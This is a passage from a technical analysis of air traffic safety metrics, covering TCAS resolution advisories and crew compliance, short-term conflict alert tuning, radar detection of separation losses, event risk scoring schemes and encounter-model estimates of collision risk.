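There is a good case for discounting these RAs in a measure of failed separation. If both aircraft level off as cleared, they never lose separation, and under ICAO's geometric test the RA is a nuisance because the vertical distance never falls below 750 feet. The crew were also already about to do what the RA requires. The number of such RAs depends on how fast aircraft climb and how often two flows of traffic cross. An airline that bought aircraft with better climb performance could have more RAs on the same route, even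 if crews and controllers made no more mistakes.

One argument for counting them is that a mistake could produce the same recording. Suppose the crew had misheard the clearance and meant to climb to FL140, the other aircraft's level. TCAS would issue the same RA at the same moment. A pilot who reacted after 5 seconds and levelled off at 0.25 g would climb another 405 feet and stop 1,095 feet below the other aircraft, less than 100 feet from FL130. In a classification based on miss distance, this would look like a normal level-off at 1,000 feet, although TCAS had prevented a serious loss of separation. The 7% in the American data could include such cases, and the radar data alone cannot show how many.

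An RA can disturb other traffic even when nobody has made a mistake. In one European encounter, an aircraft was climbing to FL70 below two others that were circling at FL80 and FL90 while waiting to land. All three received RAs, and the two upper aircraft had to climb. This is unusual in the United States. In 97% of cases where both aircraft in a 1,000-foot level-off had TCAS, only the one levelling off received an RA.

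A level-off RA that occurs while both crews are following their clearances is evidence of a mismatch between the alert and the airspace, because TCAS has no data on the altitudes at which the aircraft will level off. When many occur at the same crossing point, they are also evidence of a poor procedure, since the route relies on crews slowing their climb in time and leaves little room for error. Analysts should count these RAs as a separate category of activation, and remove one from an estimate of demands only after checking each crew's clearance.

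### How crews responded

Radar data also show whether crews followed their RAs, though less precisely than flight recorders do. In the terminal areas, EUROCONTROL's analysts assessed compliance only for RAs to climb or descend, because smaller changes in vertical speed were hard to distinguish from errors in the radar altitude. Crews followed about 60% of these 46 RAs. With so few cases, chance alone could shift that figure by about 14 percentage points either way. The study also reports that crews followed 38% of climb RAs and 50% of descend RAs, which cannot both be right if the overall figure is 60%.

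All 19 failures involved intruders without TCAS, so the other aircraft could not make up for the missing manoeuvre. About 12 of the intruders were flying below the controlled airspace and transmitting 7000, the general code for visual flights, so it is unlikely that a controller was handling them. Their pilots probably relied on sight alone. Most of the crews that did not respond were flying business jets for charter companies.

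In five encounters, crews did not follow their RAs and the aircraft passed less than 0.5 NM and 200 feet apart. In one, a business jet received an RA to climb when a light aircraft was 0.4 NM away with 150 feet of vertical separation. The pilot descended slightly instead, crossed the other aircraft's altitude and passed it at 0.2 NM and 60 feet. In another, a business jet stayed level through an RA to climb and a second one to climb faster, and passed an aircraft at 0.25 NM and 50 feet. Its pilot had ignored a different RA two minutes earlier. These five cases are better evidence of danger than the compliance rate because they do not depend on how an analyst defines a correct response.

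EUROCONTROL recommended redesigning the airspace so that fewer light aircraft flew close below airliners. It argued that pilots who receive frequent RAs in such places come to see them as nuisances and ignore them. This is plausible, but the radar data could not show why any pilot had failed to respond.

Michalski and Drozdowski studied far more cases. They used both methods that IATA and EUROCONTROL offer airlines, and the results after eight seconds differ most in the share of opposite responses.

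| Response after 8 seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | no such category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

Most of the opposite responses under Method A came from level-off RAs. For level-offs that stopped a climb, the average vertical speed when the RA began was above 2,100 feet a minute, so a pilot who responded as the designers assumed would still be in Method A's opposite category after 8 seconds. The 34% therefore largely reflects how fast aircraft were climbing or descending when the RA sounded.

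Method B's figure of 1% can understate opposite responses, because the method counts a response as opposite only if the crew changes the vertical speed the wrong way. If a crew slows its climb from 2,100 to 1,000 feet a minute, Method B counts the response as weak, even if the aircraft is still climbing after 12 seconds, when an ideal pilot would have levelled off. Under Method A, 11% of RAs that lasted at least 16 seconds still had an opposite response at that point, when the crews had had plenty of time to respond. SKYbrary's summary of the study, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* (2025), leaves open which method is better and suggests that data from the aircraft could settle the question.

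RAs to climb or descend had the lowest rate of full compliance. Under Method B, crews fully followed 31% of them after eight seconds, compared with 63% of level-off RAs. Comparing this 31% with the 60% from the terminal areas does not show whether crews improved or got worse. The earlier study recorded only whether the crew complied, while the later one also has a category for weak responses. If weak responses count as compliance, the later figure rises to 70%.

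Under Method B, airline crews followed 59% of RAs and business jet crews followed 40%, a difference that agrees with the earlier study. When an RA changed partway through an encounter, crews followed the second RA 48% of the time and the first 38% of the time under Method A. Most second RAs were level-offs that came once the first manoeuvre had gained enough vertical distance. Of the 29 that ordered a climb or descent, crews followed 9 (31%), compared with 24% of first RAs of the same kind. Some of these 29 came because the first manoeuvre was not working, so a poor response left little time for another attempt.

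Following the RA also seemed to increase the distance between aircraft. Among climb and descend RAs where the aircraft passed within 1 NM and 1,000 feet, the average vertical distance was about 450 feet when the crew followed the RA, 310 feet when they responded too weakly and 230 feet when they responded in the opposite direction. Only five of these 38 crews followed the RA, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The sample may also understate the benefit, because it excludes encounters where a good response took the aircraft more than 1,000 feet apart.

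### Flights with RAs switched off

Mode S transponders also report whether TCAS is working and in which mode. Michalski and Drozdowski used these reports to look for flights that could not have received an RA. They examined 122,068 airline flights over 14 days. On 696 of them (0.6%), the transponder reported that TCAS was limited to TAs. Crews sometimes choose this mode briefly during parallel approaches, so they excluded anything below FL100 or shorter than five minutes. On another 1,715 flights (1.4%), the transponder reported for more than five minutes that TCAS was not operating.

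Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of the TA-only flights happened because crews selected the wrong mode. The display still shows surrounding traffic in that mode, so a crew can easily miss the mistake. Of the 414 aircraft involved, 291 appeared on only one day, which fits a crew error. Others appeared on up to 10 days, which suggests a technical fault, possibly in the message rather than in TCAS itself. Fourteen aircraft reported their TCAS out of service on every day of the sample, although European rules generally limit flight without a working TCAS to 10 days.

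These flights have little effect on the RA count, which is at most about 2% too low if they would otherwise have had RAs at the normal rate. They matter more for safety. If the other aircraft in a conflict also has no working TCAS, the encounter will not appear in the downlink data, and an analyst can find it only by searching the radar tracks for aircraft that passed too close.

### When the alerting logic changes

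RA counts collected over a long period also depend on the version of TCAS in use. EUROCONTROL had identified two serious problems in version 7.0. TCAS did not always reverse an RA properly when the first manoeuvre was failing, which added to the risk of collision. Crews also misunderstood the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" and sometimes changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction. Version 7.1 changed the reversal logic and replaced the instruction with "level off".

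RA types and compliance rates recorded before the level-off RA was introduced are not comparable with those recorded after. Under version 7.0, some RAs allowed the aircraft to keep climbing or descending more slowly, but a level-off RA always requires a vertical speed of zero. A crew that slowed from 3,000 to 1,000 feet a minute might have complied with the old RA but would not comply with the new one.

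The mix of RAs differed greatly between the two European studies. RAs to adjust vertical speed made up 35% in the terminal areas under version 7.0, while level-off RAs made up 65% in core airspace under version 7.1. The share of RAs to monitor vertical speed fell from 37% to 12%. Much of the difference is probably due to altitude rather than the new version. The terminal-area data came mostly from low altitudes, where visual traffic causes many RAs to monitor vertical speed, and the later data came mostly from higher altitudes, where level-offs are more common. Measuring the effect of the new version would require data from the same airspace before and after the change.

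The new wording may have solved the problem of crews changing their vertical speed the wrong way. Under Method B, only one crew in 759 clearly did so after a level-off RA. But the terminal-area study did not assess responses to the old instruction, so it has no earlier rate for comparison.

Switching from TCAS II to ACAS Xa could change the total number of RAs as well as their types, because the two systems do not alert in all the same encounters. Analysts can estimate the effect by simulating both systems on the same recorded encounters. Suppose TCAS II would have issued 100 RAs in a set of encounters and ACAS Xa 70. If every aircraft then switched to ACAS Xa and the recorded number fell from 100 to 84, the raw series would show a 16% improvement. But ACAS Xa should have produced only 70 RAs if traffic was separated as before, so the number of encounters that cause an RA would have risen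 by 20%.

Such a simulation works better for totals than for individual alerts. Analysts have to estimate the aircraft's positions between radar updates, and small errors in altitude can create an RA that never happened or remove one that did. EUROCONTROL nevertheless found that simulation and downlink data gave equivalent overall results. In 1989, the Civil Aviation Authority recorded alerts on a British Airways Boeing 737 and compared them with a simulation based on ground radar (Howson 1992, *TCAS II*). The simulation produced 77 TAs against aircraft that reported their altitude, of which Howson could match 43 to TAs recorded on board. Recorded tracks also include the crew's response to the original RA. If a crew climbed in response to TCAS II, the simulation would test ACAS Xa on a path that the aircraft might not have flown with the newer system.

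The same trial shows that a long series of RA rates can mislead if analysts ignore changes in the collision-avoidance logic. The 737 had an estimated one RA per 108 flight hours, about 67 times the rate in core European airspace three decades later. The estimate rests on only four RAs, so the true rate could have been anywhere between about one per 40 hours and one per 400. Even the lowest rate in that range is 18 times the later rate. Better separation could explain part of the fall, but the aircraft also carried an early version of the logic and flew different routes in different airspace.

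Howson also found that 95% of the TAs against altitude-reporting aircraft occurred in routine circumstances. He recommended lowering their vertical threshold from 1,200 feet to less than the standard separation between aircraft, which would have reduced the number of TAs without changing how far apart aircraft flew. To distinguish the effects of such changes in alerting rules from real changes in aircraft spacing, analysts need to know which version of the system each aircraft carried. Michalski and Drozdowski had to assume that every aircraft had version 7.1, as European rules required. That assumption will no longer work while some airlines use ACAS Xa and others use TCAS II.

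## Controller alerts and measured losses of separation

The number of RAs changes with the version of TCAS, the speed at which aircraft climb and the amount of visual traffic, so it is a poor measure of how well controllers keep aircraft apart. Control centres and regulators therefore also count STCA alerts and losses of separation. Many conflicts produce one of these but no RA. For example, a controller may turn an aircraft in good time after an STCA alert, or two aircraft may pass 4 NM apart where the minimum is 5 NM, still too far apart for TCAS to issue an RA.

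### Logging and tuning STCA

Control centres can record STCA alerts together with the radar picture, so the alerts can be counted even if nobody writes a report. The count still depends on how the centre has set up its STCA.

In its guidelines for STCA, EUROCONTROL (2017) tells service providers to monitor the system's performance and analyse reports from pilots and controllers. To choose the settings, a provider collects recordings of pairs of aircraft, sorts them by type of encounter and runs them through STCA offline. It can then compare the alerts with its performance requirements and look for places where alerts cluster.

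The main trade-off is between warning time and unwanted alerts. Suppose two aircraft are closing at 600 knots, or 10 NM a minute, where the separation minimum is 5 NM. An STCA that looks two minutes ahead alerts when they are 25 NM apart, and one that looks one minute ahead alerts at 15 NM. The longer setting gives a controller who has forgotten about the conflict an extra minute to act, but it causes an unnecessary alert if the controller had planned to turn one aircraft at 20 NM. EUROCONTROL notes that providers may limit the maximum warning time to keep nuisance alerts at an acceptable level.

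Local traffic also affects the count. At Semmerzake, a military control centre in Belgium, EUROCONTROL (2009) found many nuisance alerts from aircraft flying in formation and from primary radar tracks, which come from radar echoes rather than transponder replies. EUROCONTROL also reports that Malta's service provider asked for help in March 2010 because nuisance alerts from STCA and MSAW were distracting its controllers. The SESAR Joint Undertaking points out that airspace around airports needs its own settings because aircraft turn more often there and the separation minima are smaller.

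Better data can reduce nuisance alerts without shortening the warning time. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced short-term conflict alert (STCA) with down-linked parameters* describes a version, tested in Milan, that uses the level the crew has selected and how sharply the aircraft is turning. If a crew mishears a clearance and selects the wrong level, STCA can predict the aircraft's path more accurately from the selected level than from the controller's cleared level.

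### The PASS study

EUROCONTROL commissioned the PASS study to find out how STCA performs and how it interacts with TCAS. *Performance and safety Aspects of Short-term Conflict Alert* (Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud, 2010) reports the results. The researchers analysed 180 real events in which at least one of the two systems had alerted. Most of the data came from French, Swiss and German control centres in 2007 and 2008, and the rest from published reports in five other countries. They then simulated STCA and TCAS on a large set of artificial conflicts based on European radar recordings.

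In the real events, STCA alerted an average of 26 seconds before the aircraft lost separation in en-route airspace and 20 seconds before in approach airspace. These times are much shorter than the 90 to 120 seconds usually quoted, partly because that figure covers the time until the aircraft are closest. At a closing speed of 600 knots, two aircraft on a collision course break a 5 NM minimum 30 seconds before they meet. The sample also contained more serious incidents than normal operations would.

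Controllers gave their first instruction about 10 seconds after the alert on average, and pilots typically began to manoeuvre about 10 seconds after that. Together these delays use up all of the average warning time in approach airspace and leave about six seconds en route. Controllers did not react to 14% of the alerts, but this is not a failure rate because some of those alerts may not have needed a reaction.

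For the simulation, the researchers graded each conflict by how much of the required separation would have remained if nobody had intervened. They also identified three strategies that providers follow. A liberal STCA is meant to alert only for large infringements, an intermediate one for moderate or large infringements, and a conservative one for any infringement. An alert that counts as genuine at one centre can therefore count as a nuisance at another.

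| Separation that would have remained | Liberal | Intermediate | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than half the minimum | Genuine | Genuine | Genuine |
| Half to four-fifths | Nuisance | Genuine | Genuine |
| Four-fifths to the full minimum | Nuisance | Nuisance | Genuine |
| The full minimum or more | Nuisance | Nuisance | Nuisance |

Suppose a centre logs 100 alerts, with 10, 20, 30 and 40 in these four rows, respectively. Its nuisance rate is 90% under the liberal definition, 70% under the intermediate one and 40% under the conservative one. Published nuisance rates are comparable only if the providers used the same definition.

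All the simulated versions of STCA alerted at similar rates for the most serious conflicts. For milder conflicts, liberal settings produced up to 100 times fewer alerts than the others. Optional features, such as using the cleared or selected level, cut nuisance alerts by a factor of 3 to about 50. New settings or features alone could therefore sharply reduce a centre's STCA count.

In the simulation, STCA reduced separation infringements at least fivefold under every strategy except the liberal one. This probably overstates the benefit, because the simulated controllers always reacted, after a fixed delay. If STCA cut 100 infringements to 20, but controllers failed to react to 14% of the alerts that would have prevented one, about 31 infringements would remain, a roughly threefold reduction. The team had planned an experiment with real controllers and pilots but lacked the money for it.

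Aveneau and colleagues concluded that providers cannot tune STCA to prevent RAs altogether, since every version they tested sometimes alerted in the same conflicts as TCAS. Longer warnings reduced the overlap by giving controllers more time to act before an RA, but they also brought more nuisance alerts. An RA after an STCA alert does not prove that the controller was slow, because in some conflicts even a prompt controller would not have had time to prevent it.

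The study also proposed performance targets. One is that a conservative STCA should alert in fewer than 80% of the encounters in which the aircraft would have kept their separation. A system can meet this limit even if most of its alerts are nuisances. Suppose a centre has 1,000 such encounters and 100 real conflicts, and STCA alerts in 700 of the former and 95 of the latter. The system meets the limit, but 88% of its alerts are nuisances. A provider concerned about distracting controllers should also track the share of alerts that are nuisances.

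### Detecting losses of separation from radar

Software detects a loss of separation by comparing the recorded positions of each pair of aircraft. It registers a loss when the horizontal and vertical distances are both below their minimums at the same time. Two aircraft 4 NM apart horizontally and 800 feet apart vertically have lost separation if the horizontal minimum is 5 NM, but not in a terminal area where it is 3 NM.

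The positions being compared must be from the same moment. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers more than half a nautical mile between radar updates four seconds apart, so comparing one aircraft's new position with the other's old one can produce a false loss of separation or hide a real one. The software must also apply the correct minimum. If a pilot has agreed to keep another aircraft in sight and stay clear of it, the usual radar minimum does not apply, and the software should not register a loss when the two come closer than that.

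A count of losses doesn't distinguish slow approaches from fast ones. Suppose that in each of two pairs, aircraft at the same level come within 4.5 NM of each other, where the minimum is 5 NM. In the first pair, the aircraft behind is catching up at 20 knots and would need more than 13 minutes to reach the other. In the second, the aircraft are closing head-on at 900 knots and would meet in 18 seconds. If the aircraft then turned away, PASS would place both cases in its mildest grade of infringement, because it graded distance alone.

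CANSO's *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026) proposes tracking time to conflict in addition to the usual measures of compliance with separation minima. CANSO, the trade body for air traffic service providers, expects the measure to help providers with few staff concentrate on the encounters that matter most.

### ARIA and the ranking of encounters

The FAA uses the Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA) system to find encounters worth investigating. MITRE, the non-profit research organisation that developed ARIA, says in *Training a Stronger Lens on Aviation Safety Risk* that the system automatically analyses radar and other surveillance data in near-real time. Its algorithms use factors such as speed, altitude and trajectory to find possible safety problems, then rank them for closer investigation.

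Distance alone would be a poor basis for the ranking, as it would be for TCAS alerts. Software that projects flight paths forward can rank a fast-converging pair above a pair flying in line with a constant gap. If one of the converging aircraft turns so that they will pass 2 NM apart, the risk falls, even though the distance between them keeps shrinking for some seconds. FAA slides (2019) show ARIA's calculation as a level of risk that changes over time.

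Ranking by risk can also identify encounters that a check against separation minima might miss. The FAA lists missed approaches, flight close to terrain, and encounters between instrument and visual flights among the events it wants to analyse more. It had built ARIA into its quality assurance by June 2019, and it deployed the part covering airborne aircraft in autumn 2020, according to MITRE's *Aviation Safety Assessments Cover New Ground*.

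Reviewers then judge the software's findings. For the most important events, the FAA rates severity by how close the aircraft came, how fast they were closing and how well the protective layers worked, and it also considers how likely the event is to recur. ARIA is better suited to choosing cases than to producing a trend, because the number of cases would rise if the FAA lowered the risk level at which an encounter goes to reviewers, even if traffic did not change. Finding encounters also does not ensure that anyone acts on them. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists a lack of proactive data sharing and safety analysis among the problems behind the Washington collision.

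### The European rate

Under a 2019 regulation, the European Union's performance scheme calculates a rate of separation infringements by dividing the number of infringements in a state's airspace by the flight hours that controllers handled there. The count includes only infringements that had a safety impact and to which air traffic services, or the communication, navigation and surveillance services that support them, contributed.

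This suits a scheme for judging service providers, but it leaves out some of the events that the upstream layers are supposed to prevent. If a crew climbs through its assigned level through no fault of the controller, the aircraft may lose separation and receive an RA without adding to the rate. The rate also depends on how investigators assess causes and safety impact. An analyst comparing infringements with RAs should start from every loss in the radar data and record the contribution of air traffic services separately.

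The scheme also monitors whether providers use automatic recording to detect and analyse infringements. A provider that starts using it may find unreported losses of separation, so its rate could rise even if its controllers perform as well as before.

### Reading the three counts together

Suppose a control centre handles the same number of flight hours in each of two years and does not change its STCA settings, but RAs rise from 20 in the first year to 30 in the second. The table gives two versions of the second year that would each produce this rise.

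| | First year | Second year, more conflicts | Second year, fewer conflicts resolved in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STCA alerts | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Losses of separation | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| RAs | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Losses per 100 STCA alerts | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| RAs per 100 losses | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If there are more conflicts, all three counts rise by half and the ratios stay the same. Controllers still resolve the same share of conflicts after an alert, but more conflicts reach that stage, so the centre should look at its routes, its traffic flow and how early its controllers plan. If fewer conflicts are resolved in time, STCA alerts stay level while losses of separation rise, and the centre should ask why controllers or crews reacted later or less effectively. The RA count is 30 in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

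RAs could also rise to 30 while STCA alerts stayed at 1,000 and losses at 200. That would suggest a cause that affects TCAS more than separation, such as faster climbs towards assigned levels or a new version of the alerting logic.

The larger counts also give stronger evidence that the underlying rate has changed. If the rate stayed the same, a rise from 20 RAs in one year to 30 or more in another would occur by chance in about one in ten pairs of years. A rise from 200 independent losses of separation to 300 or more would occur in less than one in 100,000.

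### Matching the events

The ratios in the table make sense only if the three counts describe the same encounters. The example assumes that every loss followed an STCA and every RA followed a loss. In real data, the three sets only partly overlap. Most European RAs come before any loss of separation, and many are never followed by one. Aveneau and colleagues also found events with an RA but no STCA, for instance because STCA was out of service or the other aircraft was a military or visual flight that it did not cover.

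Checking whether an STCA alert came before each loss of separation can reverse the diagnosis, for example in the version of the second year in which alerts stayed at 1,000 and losses rose to 300.

| Losses of separation | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| After an STCA alert | 180 | 180 |
| Without an earlier STCA alert | 20 | 120 |
| Total | 200 | 300 |

In both years, 18% of short-term conflict alerts (STCA) were followed by a loss of separation, so controllers and crews responded to alerts as effectively in the second year as in the first. However, many more losses occurred without an alert in the second year. More aircraft may have manoeuvred suddenly, or STCA may have been switched off in part of the airspace. Retraining controllers to respond faster to alerts would not solve either problem.

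To match records from radar, short-term conflict alerts (STCAs) and resolution advisories (RAs), the analyst needs the identity of both aircraft and a common clock. The records must cover the same airspace and dates. The analyst then groups all events between two aircraft into one encounter, so that an STCA that stops and restarts, or an RA in each cockpit, is not counted twice. The RA downlink has no timestamp, so the order of an RA and an STCA a few seconds apart may remain uncertain.

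Some RAs do not belong in the comparison. PASS examined radar data on 880 encounters with an RA. Of these, 16% were intentional, such as fighters intercepting a civil aircraft, and another 7% involved a "ghost", an intruder that did not exist or was not where its transponder reported. The analyst should also exclude RAs against aircraft that STCA does not cover, because controllers could not have received an alert about them. Those encounters still matter for safety, so the analyst should count them separately.

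Authorities in different countries monitor TCAS events in different ways, which makes their data harder to combine. EASA's *COCAM* project surveyed European authorities and service providers to identify what they would have to harmonise before their data could be compared or merged. STCA settings also differ between providers. An analyst can avoid this problem by running all the recorded tracks through one version of STCA offline, but the tracks will still reflect how controllers responded to the original alerts.

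A matched record can still overstate STCA's effect. If an alert sounds and the aircraft then keep their separation, the controller may have been about to turn one of them anyway. In some of the PASS events, the controller's first instruction came before the alert. The analyst therefore also needs the time of each instruction from the voice recordings. Even then, the controller may have planned an instruction before the alert and given it just after.

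## Turning counts into collision risk

A plain count gives a routine RA or a minor loss of separation the same weight as a near collision. CANSO points out that some encounters could have ended badly even though the aircraft kept their separation.

Analysts can give dangerous events more weight in two ways. Experts can review an event and judge how much protection was left, or modellers can estimate how often events of that kind would end in a collision.

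### EUROCONTROL's barrier review

In 2015, EUROCONTROL and 14 service providers reviewed 90 serious losses of separation in en-route airspace. These were 36% of the 248 events rated A or B, the two most serious classes, in European reports. For each, the reviewers identified which layer of protection, or barrier, had ended the danger. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) gives the results.

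| What ended the danger | Events |
|---|---|
| Air traffic control | 49 |
| The crew's response to TCAS, or a geometry in which TCAS would not intervene | 37 |
| Late visual avoidance by a pilot | 1 |
| Chance | 3 |

The 37 events in the second row are not all successes for TCAS, because EUROCONTROL combined two different outcomes.

Seven of the 90 events were in class A. In three of them, a controller had overlooked an aircraft close to the one receiving an instruction. One involved an aircraft without a working transponder, and another involved a misunderstanding over the radio. In the other two, a crew did not follow an RA. Every barrier had failed in those two events, and they ended safely only by chance. EUROCONTROL therefore made RAs that crews do not follow one of its five safety priorities.

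Two out of seven is 29%, but with so few events the underlying share could be anywhere from about 4% to 71%. The figure also does not show how often crews ignore RAs, because ignoring one makes an event more likely to end up in class A. The review is more useful for showing how the last barriers fail.

### Scoring what was left

Service providers in the European Union grade losses of separation with EUROCONTROL's Risk Analysis Tool (RAT). EUROCONTROL's *RAT Guidance Material* (2020) divides severity into risk of collision and controllability.

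The risk of collision depends on how much separation remained and how fast the aircraft were closing when they lost the required separation. Assessors express the horizontal and vertical distances as percentages of their required minimums and use the higher percentage, along with the worse of the two closing rates. If two aircraft pass 2.5 NM and 600 feet apart where the minimums are 5 NM and 1,000 feet, they have kept 50% of the horizontal minimum and 60% of the vertical minimum, so assessors use 60%.

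Controllability describes how much control people and systems had over the situation. Assessors score whether the controller detected the conflict, made a sound plan and carried it out. They then score how well the controller and crews recovered. A close pass therefore gets a lower score if somebody was managing it than if the aircraft missed each other by luck.

Only some RAs affect the RAT score. If the controller gave an adequate instruction before the crew reacted to TCAS, the assessors mark the RA as not applicable. If the controller did not, and the RA was useful under ICAO's definition, it adds points to the score for air traffic control because air traffic control's protections had failed. A crew that follows the RA adds no further points, while EUROCONTROL treats a crew that ignores or opposes it as the worst case. The RAT therefore comes closer to counting demands on TCAS than to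 counting its activations.

Assessors can lower the closing-rate score by one step if there is good evidence that both pilots saw each other and could have acted. This rule may be too generous, because pilots can misjudge what they see or look at the wrong aircraft. In EUROCONTROL's survey of 3,800 pilots, over 70% of the RAs that pilots failed to follow without a valid reason involved a pilot who believed the intruder was in sight.

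Another method, event risk classification, is intended for aviation organisations in general. *The ARMS Methodology for Operational Risk Assessment in Aviation Organisations*, which the ARMS Working Group developed between 2007 and 2010, has analysts give every event a risk value at its first review. They consider how bad the most credible accident would have been and how effective the remaining barriers were. According to ICAO (2024), the judgement about barriers replaces the usual estimate of likelihood. The value describes the risk in that one event, and ICAO's *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (2021) warns against reading it as the risk of all similar events.

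The European Risk Classification Scheme works in a similar way but fixes the weight of each barrier. EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* reproduces the rules from an EU regulation of 2020. For a collision in the air, the barriers and their weights are as follows, in order:

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| Planning before the flight | 2 |
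| Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 |
| Situational awareness and action | 2 |
| Warning systems, and action on them | 3 |
| Late recovery | 1 |
| Protections, including chance | 1 |

The assessor identifies the barrier that stopped the event, then adds its weight to those of any later barriers that remained. Earlier barriers do not count, because they failed to stop the event.

### One RA, five scores

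Suppose a controller overlooks a conflict and a 150-seat airliner climbs towards another aircraft. TCAS issues an RA, the crew follows it, and the aircraft pass safely. More than 100 people could have died, so the event is rated X, the highest severity.

The warning system stopped the event, which gives 3 points. Late recovery adds 1 if the crew could still have seen and avoided the other aircraft. Chance adds 1 because the aircraft might have missed each other anyway. The total is then 5, which the scheme converts to a barrier score of 3. This makes the event an X3, with a numerical value of 1,000. An actual collision would be an X0, with a value of 1,000,000.

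Small changes to the story give very different results:

| What happened | Points | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller noticed in time and turned one aircraft | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 | X4 | 100 |
| The crew followed the RA in clear weather | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | X3 | 1,000 |
| The crew followed the RA in cloud and could not have seen the other aircraft | 3 + 1 = 4 | X2 | 10,000 |
| The crew ignored the RA, but a pilot saw the other aircraft and turned away | 1 + 1 = 2 | X1 | 100,000 |
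| The crew ignored the RA and the aircraft missed by chance | 1 | X1 | 100,000 |

X3 and X4 are in the scheme's yellow band (elevated risk), and X1 and X2 are in the red band (high risk). The ranking is sensible, but by convention each step in the barrier score multiplies the value by ten, whichever barrier is responsible. Unlike the RAT, the scheme leaves out how close the aircraft came, so the two methods can rank the same events differently.

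EASA provides the numerical values so that analysts can add events together, and ICAO considers such totals adequate for monitoring safety performance. However, the totals can be very unstable. If an airline has ten X3 events in one year, its total is 10,000. If it has nine X3 events and one X1 the next year, the count is still ten but the total is 109,000. The extra weight is justified because one crew came much closer to disaster, but a single event is weak evidence that the airline's safety has changed. An analyst should publish the number of events in each class alongside the total.

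### Whether assessors agree

The schemes break one large judgement into several smaller ones, which should make scores more consistent. There seems to be little or no published evidence that separate assessors reach the same score.

EUROCONTROL calls a RAT score a starting point for discussion and recommends that panels moderate the results. Assessors can hide the running score so that it does not influence their answers. The tool also calculates a reliability factor, which falls when assessors leave a question unanswered because they lack data or cannot agree. If the factor for severity is 70% or less, EUROCONTROL recommends classifying the severity as "not determined".

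This factor mainly measures how complete the answers are. Two panels could both reach 100% by answering every question, yet disagree about whether the controller's plan was adequate. EUROCONTROL says the questions on controllability are usually harder to score than those on distance and closing rate, so panels probably disagree most about controllability. A service provider could check this by having two panels score the same 50 events and comparing the results.

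In the European scheme, if two assessors disagree only about whether the crew could have seen the other aircraft, one will give the RA a value of 1,000 and the other will give it 10,000.

### Encounter models and the risk ratio

Modellers estimate the effect of TCAS by simulating the same encounters with and without it. They start from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come close to each other. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) used a model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from nine months of American radar data, drawing on 393,077 encounters in 24 million flight hours.

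The team generated 500,000 artificial encounters from the model. Most randomly chosen encounters would have been harmless, so the team chose dangerous ones more often and gave each of them less weight to compensate. It then simulated every encounter both without TCAS and with different combinations of equipment and pilot response.

Actual collisions are rare even in a simulation of this size, so the team counted near midair collisions, in which aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Without TCAS, about 0.3% of encounters ended this way. The effect of TCAS is the risk ratio:

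risk ratio = probability of a near collision with TCAS ÷ probability without TCAS

A ratio of 10% means TCAS prevents nine near collisions in ten. The table compares the American results with earlier ones from a European encounter model. The last column includes only one of the changes in version 7.1, the new logic for reversing an RA.

| Situation | US, version 7.0 | US, version 7.1 | Europe, version 7.0 | Europe, new reversal logic |
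|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews follow their RAs | 1.61% | 1.59% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| One crew ignores its RA | 9.85% | 9.61% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| The intruder has no TCAS | 12.46% | 12.29% | 23.1% | 22.1% |

The other aircraft's behaviour affects the ratio far more than the TCAS version does. In the American model with version 7.0, the ratio is about six times higher when one crew ignores its RA than when both crews follow theirs.

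TCAS can also cause a near collision that would not have happened without it. Suppose a set of encounters would produce 10,000 near collisions without TCAS. If every aircraft has version 7.0 and both crews follow their RAs, 130 of these still happen and TCAS causes 31 new ones. If one crew in each encounter ignores its RA, 536 still happen and TCAS causes 449 new ones.

The European ratios are higher partly because fewer aircraft in the European encounters were flying level, and TCAS has more trouble predicting the altitude of an aircraft that is climbing or descending. Between 60% and 75% of aircraft in the American encounters were level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European ones. Against intruders without TCAS, the American risk ratio was 10.8% if the intruder was level and 16.1% if it was not.

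Airspace with a lower risk ratio can still have more near collisions per flight hour if encounters are more frequent. The American data contained an encounter every 61 flight hours, and the European data one every 432. If one crew in every encounter ignored its RA, the models would give about 5.0 near collisions per million flight hours in the United States and 1.5 in Europe. The American rate would be more than three times the European rate, although the American risk ratio is less than half the European one.

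### The fivefold estimate

In Espindle and colleagues' comparison, the European model gives a risk ratio of 23.1% when only one of the two aircraft has TCAS or only one crew follows its RA. That is a reduction in midair collision risk of about 4.3 times. When both crews follow their RAs, the model gives a fiftyfold reduction. The 23.1% is the comparison's closest figure to the common claim that TCAS cuts the risk in Europe about fivefold (a risk ratio of 20%).

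A fivefold average is therefore plausible. The European model would produce it if about 85% of the collision risk without TCAS came from encounters in which only one aircraft responds to TCAS. But the average also assumes that at least one crew always follows its RA correctly.

Real crews do worse. In European radar data from 2009, crews made no response or an opposite one to 26% of climb and descend RAs below FL135, according to EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010). Suppose the intruder has no TCAS and the crew ignores 26% of its RAs. TCAS gives no benefit in those encounters, so their risk ratio is 100%:

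0.74 × 23.1% + 0.26 × 100% ≈ 43%

The reduction is then only about 2.3-fold. This figure is rough because it treats weak responses as full ones and opposite responses as no response, and because crews may be less likely to ignore an RA in the most dangerous encounters. It still shows that the fivefold estimate depends heavily on how pilots respond.

### The calculation behind version 7.1

EUROCONTROL used recorded events to estimate the collision risk from failed reversals and from the misunderstood instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust", the two problems that version 7.1 was meant to fix.

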